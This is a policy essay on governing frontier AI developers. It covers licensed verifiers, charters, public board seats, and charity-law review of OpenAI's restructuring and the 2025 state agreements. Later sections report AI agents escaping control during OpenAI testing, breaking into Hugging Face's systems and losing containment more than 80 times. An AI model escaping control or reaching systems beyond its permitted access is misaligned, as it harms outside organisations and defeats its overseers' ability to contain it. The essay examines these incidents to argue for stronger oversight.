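Ball's proposal does not require a mission guardian. A legislature could add one to the conditions for certification, perhaps offering full protection to developers with a guardian and only the presumption to others. That would reward the structure more than the evidence of its effects justifies. A safer rule would give the same protection to every developer that meets the safety standard, and would have the private body send its findings directly to the guardian where there is one.

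Several private bodies would compete for developers' business, which Ball hopes will lower costs and encourage better methods. Competition can also lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of any private body it found negligent, and every developer under that body would lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax overseer. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the same one, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

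Independence is another difficulty, since the people most able to judge advanced AI have often worked for its developers and may own their shares. Ball considers making staff sell such holdings, barring recent industry employees from the overseers' boards and capping their share of the staff. (He was a fellow at Fathom, which campaigns for competing licensed verifiers.)

There is also hardly any market for private verification yet. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small organisations that do the strongest independent work with whatever access they can negotiate. It concludes that governments should license private verifiers so that money and talent flow into the field. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* starts from the same shortage but recommends that government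 do the checking first and hand work to approved private bodies only once a healthy market exists. This order is more prudent for developers whose models are already dangerous, because licensing verifiers does not create expertise.

### A federal charter or licence for approved structures

McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a federal charter, which Frazier also supports, as a way to make an approved structure compulsory. A federal regulator could impose whatever governance requirements it thought useful, monitor the companies and revoke the charter of any company that behaved unsafely enough.

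Banking again offers a working model for vetting owners. An American bank needs a charter from a federal or state authority, which examines its proposed managers and owners before it opens. Anyone who wants to acquire 25% of a bank's votes must normally give 60 days' notice to regulators, who can object. Similar powers would let an AI regulator examine new investors before they gained influence over a guardian. But bank charters leave shareholders in control. Although regulators have much experience in deciding whether an owner is fit to run a bank, they have almost no experience in requiring a large company to put a public mission above its owners' interests.

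A charter open only to approved structures would remove the competitor problem within the country, but it would also exclude most competitors. If officials applied the minimum scores suggested earlier for an eligibility test, OpenAI and Anthropic would pass and Google would not. Google could transfer its AI business to a company under a guardian, but its shareholders would demand compensation for the loss of control. If Google refused, the other two companies would dominate American AI, protected by a legal barrier. Established developers may not object to such barriers. In 2023, OpenAI argued for licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

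The threat of revocation is also less credible than it sounds. By the time a developer behaves badly enough to lose its charter, hospitals, banks and government departments may depend on its systems. When regulators close a bank, another bank usually takes over the accounts within days, because deposits are much the same everywhere. Customers cannot switch AI systems as easily. The law would need to include lesser penalties, such as a ban on training larger models while existing services continue, and provide for somebody else to run those services if the company could not.

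Developers might also leave. A legislature can easily cover companies that merely reincorporate abroad by applying the rule to anyone who sells in its market. It is harder to stop research from moving abroad, or to stop foreign developers from releasing models that people can download.

Rules about conduct are easier to apply across borders than rules about corporate structure. A foreign developer can submit its model for a safety test without changing who owns the company. If the United States required every seller to have a mission guardian, the Chinese developer Alibaba would have to rewrite its charter or stop selling there, and the Chinese government might retaliate against American companies. A small country would have even less leverage, since a developer could withdraw from its market. Compulsory structures are therefore realistic only for a very large market or a group of countries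 acting together, and the evidence that they work is too weak to justify the diplomatic risk.

### Public directors, observers and golden shares

McDonnell and Rozenshtein also suggest that regulators require companies with approved governance to accept government-appointed directors or board observers. They would give the government one or a few seats, never a majority. Regulators would gain information and some voice without taking control, and the board would include somebody from the body ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

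A board observer can attend meetings and read papers but cannot vote. A golden share may carry only a veto, without a board seat. McDonnell and Rozenshtein compare public directors to a controversial proposal to give regulators a golden share in banks whose failure would threaten the financial system.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the closest American precedent for public seats on boards, are a discouraging example. These mortgage companies had private shareholders and a public mission to support home ownership. Until 2008 the president could appoint five of the 18 directors at each. Both companies had major accounting scandals in the early 2000s, and in September 2008 the government took control of them to prevent their collapse. By then the White House had stopped filling its seats. Public directors were a poor substitute for a strong regulator, though they did not cause the companies' failure.

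Golden shares have a better record of stopping particular transactions, provided the government wants to stop them. Britain kept such shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s. Its share in Rolls-Royce still protects a limit on foreign shareholdings. But in 1989 ministers gave up their share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company. EU law also restricts golden shares. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Britain's share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted the free movement of capital.

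Four risks apply especially to public seats at AI developers.

- **Divided loyalty.** A public director who learns at a board meeting that managers have hidden a test result may want to tell the regulator, while her duty to the company requires confidentiality. A statute would have to permit such reports, and managers would then have a reason to discuss the worst problems elsewhere.
- **Political pressure.** In 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of its sale to a Japanese company. Within months, officials used it to press the company to keep a plant in Illinois working. A share that ministers obtain for safety could just as easily protect jobs in a marginal constituency.
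- **Capture.** The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes at Volkswagen and two seats on its supervisory board. It did not expose the company's cheating on emissions tests, which American researchers and regulators uncovered. In 2015 the state's premier, who held one of the seats, let Volkswagen comment on a draft of his speech about the scandal.
- **A state that is itself racing.** A government that wants better military AI than its rivals may use its seat to speed the company up. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise this danger about regulation in general, and it is worse inside a boardroom.

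Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates the risk of giving the government a seat on a company's board. If a government director had sat on Anthropic's board in February 2026, she would have been present while the company decided whether to refuse the government's demand on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She might have helped the two sides reach agreement, but she might also have told the Pentagon how much financial pressure the company could bear. A government veto over supply to the military would have been worse still.

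Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would reduce ministers' influence over public directors. A court or a panel of scientific bodies could choose the directors, and the law could bar them from decisions about government contracts. But these safeguards may not be secure in the United States. Caputo noted in 2024 that American law had been moving against letting independent agencies constrain the president.

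Other groups could hold the seats instead. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention directors chosen by employees or by AI safety organisations. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests giving a seat to a council of experts and members of the public, or creating a golden share whose holder could stop specified breaches of the mission. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 staff. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten times the votes of ordinary stock when it listed in 2021.

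Employees know the most, but the Collective Intelligence Project warns that large financial rewards may stop them from acting in the public interest. OpenAI's staff had shares to protect when they threatened to leave in November 2023. A safety organisation would have fewer such conflicts if it took no money from developers, but nobody elects it and its views on AI risk may be unusual. A golden share limited to a few clearly defined decisions requires less of its holder than a board seat.

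Public officials don't need a board seat to get most of the information a director would receive. Large American banks have long had government examiners working permanently in their offices. An examiner has no duty to shareholders and can report directly to the regulator. But having examiners on site does not guarantee that the regulator will act. Wells Fargo's regulator knew in 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about abusive sales practices, yet the scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission did not become fully public until 2016. An AI regulator should rotate its examiners and record what it did about each serious warning.

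Public control could go much further than a few board seats. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have officials consider even nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

### Whether to regulate form or conduct

Official approval would make regulators more likely to relax their own oversight, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider perhaps the greatest risk of unusual governance. Once an agency has certified a developer's structure, later evidence against the developer also calls the agency's judgment into question. Customers and courts may treat the certificate as proof that the products are safe, although the agency has examined only who controls the company.

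A mission can also make a developer more credible when it lobbies. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company may have believed only a modest bill could pass, but legislators should still give its proposals the same scrutiny as Google's.

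The alternative is to set the same rules for every developer, whatever its legal form, because a model that can help somebody attack a power grid is equally dangerous whether a trust or a pension fund elects the developer's directors. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding, government-written standards and compulsory independent audits. They distrust the promises of all companies, including mission-driven ones.

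Regulation of conduct can cover a company's research practices and internal processes as well as its models. Ball would regulate the company as a whole because developers update their models almost weekly and any definition of an advanced model soon becomes outdated. A regulator could therefore check whether warnings from safety staff reach people with the power to stop a release. A trust with voting power, which Anthropic has and Google lacks, would be neither necessary nor sufficient to pass that check.

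Three bills before Congress in late 2026 take this general approach. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER bill in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but her original Republican partner is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

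| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each advanced model | Commerce secretary can block dangerous models |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing system | Liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on the pace of development |
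| Benefit for a mission-driven structure | None | None | None |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. MONITOR's licences are for models, so they differ from a charter that depends on who controls the company. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version of FRONTIER based a developer's duties on its computing power, revenue and spending rather than its legal structure. The heaviest duties applied to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. A small charity would have escaped them because of its size, and OpenAI's Foundation would not have reduced the company's duties.

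That bill would still have had the licensed verifiers assess each very large developer's governance along with its safety measures. It would also have required developers to disclose their beneficial owners in a federal registry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A guardian could help a developer satisfy the verifiers, but only by improving how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, King favours verifiers because a statute full of technical standards would soon be obsolete. The sponsors of SAFE AI put more weight on public authority. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a law under which "Americans’ safety never depends on a company’s promise". Her bill also treats liability differently from Ball's proposal, but the two are less opposed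 than they look, because Ball would protect developers when customers misuse a model but keep them liable if a model escaped during testing and harmed outsiders. The difficult cases will involve agents that cause harm while carrying out a customer's vague but innocent instruction.

Congress could make any of these bills more useful to mission guardians without exempting anybody from a check. It could require verifiers or government evaluators to send their findings to the guardian at the same time as to management, and protect the guardian from retaliation if it acts on them. At Anthropic, the trustees would then know what the evaluators knew before the company decided whether to release a model. At a company with no guardian, the same report could go to the independent directors.

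## Supervising a mission and reviewing attempts to abandon it

None of the three bills before Congress would let an official stop a developer from abandoning its mission. State attorneys general already have that power where a charity controls the developer. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used it to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in charge of the business. The commitments they obtained have now been in effect for a year.

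### How charity law ties assets to a purpose

A charity's directors hold its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. They can decide how to pursue that purpose, but they cannot switch to another just because it pays better or seems more useful. If the purpose becomes impossible or wasteful to pursue, a court can approve a close substitute.

In 1977 a California appeals court applied this rule strictly to Queen of Angels, a nonprofit hospital in Los Angeles. Its directors had leased the hospital to an outside company and wanted to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court stopped them because the charity existed to run a hospital, and running clinics was a different purpose. By the same reasoning, a charity that exists to guide the development of AI cannot hand that work to investors and make grants to schools instead. But OpenAI's purpose is broader than a hospital's, so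 a court might have given its directors more freedom.

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and vaguely defined to sue, so the attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Hospital and health insurer conversions

Attorneys general and insurance regulators learned to review conversions in the 1990s, after several health charities had sold themselves for less than they were worth. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a new company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to investors. It argued that it owed the public nothing because the nonprofit still existed and held the remaining shares. When consumer groups and legislators objected, it offered $100 million.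 By 1996 state officials had secured about $3.2 billion, which endowed two health foundations.

Nebraska and California passed laws on hospital sales in 1996, and about half the states had similar laws within a few years. Under California's law, a nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells to a for-profit buyer. The attorney general must hold a public meeting, can hire experts at the parties' expense, and has 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 45 days. Most other charities in the state need only give 20 days' notice before they dispose of substantially all their assets, so the law required a less thorough review of OpenAI than it does of a small hospital.

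The health conversions were mostly about money, because a foundation with $3.2 billion can pay for a great deal of health care. Money is a poorer substitute for control in AI, because a charity that gives up its power to stop a dangerous release cannot use grants to buy that power back from the new owners.

### The steps of a conversion review

Officials can review a plan only if they know about it. Blue Cross showed that a charity can give up a business in stages, none of which looks like a sale. A notice rule should therefore cover any transfer of assets or voting rights above a set size, and the creation of any subsidiary with outside investors.

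Officials then need documents, because the charity's directors and the future investors know what the business is worth and what they have promised each other, and the attorney general does not. Under California's rules, a notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so the review period does not start.

Valuation is difficult because a controlling charity gives up votes as well as a share of the profits, and ordinary share prices reflect only the profits. An outside bid is useful evidence of value, so the California judge's decision that the law did not require bidding for the HMO FHP was damaging. The attorney general should choose the valuer, since an adviser the charity's managers hire may want to please them.

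Reviewers also have to ask who would personally gain from a conversion. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the conversion of CareFirst, a nonprofit insurer seeking to sell itself for nearly $1.4 billion. He found that its board had failed to establish a fair price and had approved large payments to executives who would profit from the sale. The legislature then replaced much of the board. The case shows that a reviewer can block a conversion and the business can keep operating.

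If the reviewer approves a conversion, conditions can protect part of the mission, but someone must monitor compliance and be ready to sue. When the hospital company HCA bought a group of nonprofit hospitals in Kansas City in 2003, it promised to spend a fixed sum on improving them. The foundation created by the sale sued over the promise, and in 2013 a Missouri judge ordered HCA to pay $162 million for the shortfall. The suit could succeed because the promise specified an amount and the foundation had staff and lawyers who did not work for HCA.

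The state can also divert the money itself. In 2002 New York let the nonprofit insurer Empire Blue Cross convert to a for-profit company and took 95% of the charitable value for the state's health budget, largely to raise health workers' pay. The state's highest court upheld this in 2005. A conversion law should therefore require the proceeds to go to an independent charity with the same purpose as the original nonprofit.

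### OpenAI's plan of December 2024 and its opponents

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its capped-profit business into a PBC that would run itself. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary equity. Investors also gave it a strong reason to hurry, since half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank came to depend on a restructuring, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*.

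Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been investigating since 9 October 2024, following news reports about the plan, and had hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two weeks later former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published the open letter that gave the group Not For Private Gain its name. They argued that the nonprofit's control was itself a charitable asset and that no amount of money could make up for losing it. Their argument applied the principle behind the Queen of Angels ruling to voting control instead of a building.

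OpenAI gave way on 5 May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and that it remained committed to its founding principles. But by then OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan that the petitioners objected to most. Delaware credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court to stop the deal.

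OpenAI gave California formal notice of the revised transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the agreement. The useful part of the review took place in the year and a half before the notice, when OpenAI could still change the plan. A statutory deadline that started with the formal notice would have left the states almost no time to negotiate.

### The agreements of October 2025

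California signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware announced a statement of no objection the next day. Their terms largely match. The table lists the main terms from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and what was publicly known about each by December 2026.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Company's directors | Foundation alone appoints them, and can remove them | Kept |
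| Safety and security decisions | Company's directors may consider only the mission | In doubt since the incident of July 2026 |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require precautions, up to halting a release | Two formal requests for delay |
| Separate directors | Committee's chair, and a second within a year, sit only on the Foundation's board | Second appointed in September 2026 |
| Resources | Company provides staff and services to the Foundation free | No known staff for oversight |
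| Public report on the mission | At least once a year | None known |
| Meetings with California | Company's senior staff quarterly, Foundation directors twice a year | Nothing public |
| Notice of major changes | 21 days before the Foundation consents | No such change known |
| State's costs | Foundation pays for experts who review those changes | No use known |

The rule on safety decisions is the most unusual term. Directors of a PBC normally balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, but on "safety and security issues" OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests. The agreement does not define these issues, however, and almost any decision about a powerful model involves both commercial and safety concerns. A director could treat a launch date as a commercial matter and so consider shareholders' interests when setting it.

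The mission is also vague on safety. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings over the years and found that the latest mission statement no longer mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told the magazine that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The change may matter less than he fears, because the binding text is the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which the agreement did not change, and Delaware reads the mission as including the safe development of the technology. A director who believes that faster progress saves lives could still argue that the mission favours an early release.

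The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as the directors. The committee can stop a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so managers cannot get around the committee by setting the thresholds high. OpenAI must tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority. The committee's approval right comes from an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company.

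The 21-day notice covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a loss of the Foundation's special voting rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not give the state a veto, so Bonta or a successor would have to persuade a judge to stop the change. The Foundation may also give up its special shares. The agreement does not list this among the events that require notice, although it would probably count as a change of control.

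The Foundation's power to remove directors is weaker than its power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain calls the appointment right "sole" and the removal right "non-exclusive", so others may be able to dismiss directors whom the Foundation wants to keep. Investors with such a right could not choose a replacement, but they could put pressure on a cautious director.

California's negotiators also wanted to keep OpenAI in the state, and officials who want a company to stay are less free to threaten it with a lawsuit. The agreement opens by praising OpenAI's jobs and its billion-dollar contribution to the state's economy, and its first term keeps both headquarters in California. Bonta listed that promise among his achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025).

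Even so, the outcome was much better for the mission than OpenAI's first plan. Not For Private Gain considers the whole restructuring contrary to the charity's purpose but calls the final terms a substantial improvement. A lawsuit might have won more, or it might have failed and left OpenAI under no conditions.

### What the Foundation received

The Foundation ended up with 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

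Whether a 26% stake was a fair price depends on what the nonprofit gave up. Under the old structure, it was entitled to all returns above the investors' caps. That claim would be worth an enormous amount if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, but little if it became just a large company.

Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI would end up worth either $300 billion or $10 trillion. The table compares the average value of the two claims, leaving out the warrant.

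| Chance of the $10 trillion outcome | Old claim on everything above $1 trillion | 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $90 billion | $103 billion |
| 5% | $450 billion | $204 billion |

The charity does better under the new terms only if the chance of enormous success is below about 1.2%, and OpenAI's leaders have long said publicly that such success is likely. The warrant would return some of the difference, but a valuer who treated OpenAI as an ordinary technology company would have set the charity's price too low. California relied on a representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and neither state is known to have published the analysis behind that judgement.

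In February 2025, a group of outside investors led by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a rival, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, about 37% of the $260 billion at which investors were then preparing to value the company. OpenAI's board refused. Musk may have wanted to hurt a competitor as much as to buy it, but his bid made it harder for anyone to propose paying the nonprofit a token sum, as managers had done when converting nonprofit HMOs to for-profit companies.

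### The first year under the agreements

The strongest evidence that the Safety and Security Committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice and nobody had resisted. That is encouraging, but it also means the committee has not yet had to prevail over managers who strongly disagreed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models it delayed, or for how long. The committee's powers date from September 2024, so the delays may have come before the agreements.

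Its members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation had hired experienced people to run its grant programmes and planned to give away at least $1 billion within a year, but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This division of labour is close to the one in the plan OpenAI abandoned in May 2025.

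The Foundation cannot blame the company for the Foundation's lack of staff. Their agreement requires the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board decide if the two disagree about what that includes. However, most members of that board also sit on the board of the company, which would bear the cost.

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as a second separate director on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He knows a great deal about AI safety, and two separate directors are better than one. Read literally, California's text required more, because a "current" director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. A director from October 2025 would therefore have had to give up a seat at the company. Delaware's version requires only two directors without such a seat, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners,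 accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough.

The campaigners worry more about the directors' financial interests. They say that about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The agreement requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors, but OpenAI's board decides which directors are independent. A committee of the House of Representatives is investigating Altman's business interests.

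The company also promised a fully public report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None is known to have appeared by early December 2026, more than five weeks after the first anniversary. The agreement does not specify when the report is due or what it must contain, so OpenAI could argue that it is not yet late, and could meet the requirement with a short promotional document.

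The committee's best-known power would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the escaped AI agents were running on models that OpenAI had not released. But its wider duty to oversee "model development and deployment" covered the tests. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". This was the kind of safety decision the agreements address, but the public does not know whether anybody told the committee about it.

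Afterwards, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of its investigation. OpenAI says it also took a two-week pause and slowed some of its most advanced training runs to work on safeguards. These were expensive steps for a company about to sell shares. It is again unknown whether the Foundation ordered them or managers chose them after a public embarrassment.

In its September review of OpenAI's 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain listed three as possibly breached: the rule on safety decisions, the provision of resources, and the majority of independent directors. The group opposed the deal from the start, so it is likely to interpret unclear evidence against OpenAI. But the company could resolve several of the doubts by releasing two contracts.

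### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November, he sued both the company and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

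The complaint also accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" his inquiries by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as Smalley (2026) also reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If this is true, the agreement's regular meetings failed in their purpose, which was to give the office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations.

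OpenAI rejects California's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. His objection to OpenAI being singled out has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems. No court has yet tested either side's account.

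Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He bases the case on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on charity law. He could have brought much the same suit against Google, which has no charity above it and never signed an agreement with him.

A likely reason is that the agreement contains no penalties. It sends disputes to the San Francisco court where Bonta filed his suit, but a judge there would have to decide what "safety and security issues" means and, after finding a breach, work out a remedy. The unfair-practices law is more familiar and allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, although counting every misled customer would raise it a great deal. The main threats to OpenAI are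 the court orders and the profits at stake.

The state has sued the Foundation, which it relied on a year earlier to protect the public. The suit may be fair, since the Foundation controls the company. But any money the Foundation pays would come out of charitable assets, so the state would do better to seek it from the company, whose investors would bear most of the loss.

### Musk v. Altman and the right to sue

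Attorneys general are busy, elected and sometimes inclined to favour local employers, so it matters who else can enforce a charity's purpose. California lets a charity's directors and officers sue, along with people who have a contractual or property interest in its assets. The attorney general can also authorise someone else to sue. Ordinary members of the public have no such right, even if the charity's purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

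Donors usually cannot sue either, because a gift ends their interest in the money unless they keep some right over it. Musk argued that he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the understanding that it would remain a charity, and that this created a trust he could enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him take the argument to trial in 2026. In May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk therefore lost without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

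His defeat does not bind the attorneys general. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust case, and both states reserved their rights in 2025. They also have evidence from the trial. A coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of what witnesses had disclosed (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). He has not publicly reopened it.

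Letting more people sue would expose more neglect, but competitors could also sue for their own gain. Musk, for example, owned a competitor that stood to benefit from keeping OpenAI in court. A legislature could instead let two or three established public-interest groups ask a judge for permission to sue, provided they have no stake in a rival and any money recovered goes to the charity.

### Companies with no charity above them

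A standalone PBC is not subject to conversion review, because its assets belong to a shareholder-owned company and a stated public benefit does not make them charitable property. Its directors and enough of its shareholders (in Delaware, now only a majority of the shares) can drop the benefit without notifying an attorney general or valuing the assets. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status this way in 2024, and the public found out long afterwards.

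Anthropic is in nearly the same position. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has votes but no charitable endowment, so if shareholders abolish the trust, an attorney general would have no charity to defend. OpenAI is subject to review because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, when they wanted donations and a tax exemption.

Charities face stricter review than PBCs because donors and taxpayers paid for a charity's assets and are entitled to protection, while a PBC's assets were paid for by its investors. Imposing charity-style review on every PBC would mostly lead founders to choose an ordinary corporation instead. But the argument for leaving PBCs alone is weaker once a developer has taken grants, tax relief or contracts because of its mission. Legislators could require a developer that accepts such a benefit to give the attorney general 90 days' notice before it weakens its guardian,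 and to repay the benefit if it goes ahead.

### What a stronger agreement or statute would contain

**Separate boards.** A majority of the guardian's directors should have no seat on the company's board, no shares in the company and no business with it. If only two of the 11 directors are separate, the others can outvote them on every question, including whether to hire staff. Separate boards may disagree, but a guardian can't supervise the company without sometimes disagreeing with it. The change could take effect over two years to give the new directors time to learn the business.

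**Staff with their own budget.** The right to ask for resources has not led to any visible oversight staff. An agreement should set a minimum budget and let the guardian hire without the company's approval. At OpenAI, $20 million a year would pay for a sizeable team of engineers and lawyers and is about one ten-thousandth of the value of the Foundation's stake.

The parties could define "safety decisions" by listing those that always count, such as starting a very large training run, testing a model with dangerous skills, using it inside the company, and releasing it. A power to halt should cover all of these, since the worst incident of OpenAI's first year happened during tests. The annual report needs a due date and required contents, including how often the committee intervened and when it learned of each serious incident.

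**Automatic penalties.** A breach should trigger a penalty whether or not an attorney general is willing to sue. If the report is late or a guardian's seat stays empty, for example, the company could be barred from selling new shares or awarding any to executives until it complies. This penalty would not affect a company that kept its promises, and it would first affect the people able to fix the breach. For a serious breach, such as hiding an incident from the guardian, the company could owe a fixed percentage of its revenue to an independent charity.

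**Survival through a public offering.** OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a public listing in June 2026, the third large AI company to do so (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contractual rights will outlast the offering. The agreement does not expire at a listing, and California can refuse to end it. But the committee's powers rest on a private contract that the Foundation and the company could rewrite between themselves, as long as they tell the state first. A better agreement would put those powers in the company's charter, where new shareholders could read them, and require the attorney general's consent to weaken them.

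A state cannot easily add these terms to a signed agreement, because OpenAI would have to accept them. The listing is one opportunity to negotiate them. If it requires changes that reduce the Foundation's rights, California will get 21 days' notice and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and investors will be anxious to avoid a dispute. Any settlement of the November lawsuit would be another opportunity. For developers that are or later become charities, a legislature can require stronger review by extending the hospital rules to them. Those rules require the attorney general's consent rather than just notice, allow 90 days for review instead of 21, and require a public meeting before the attorney general decides.
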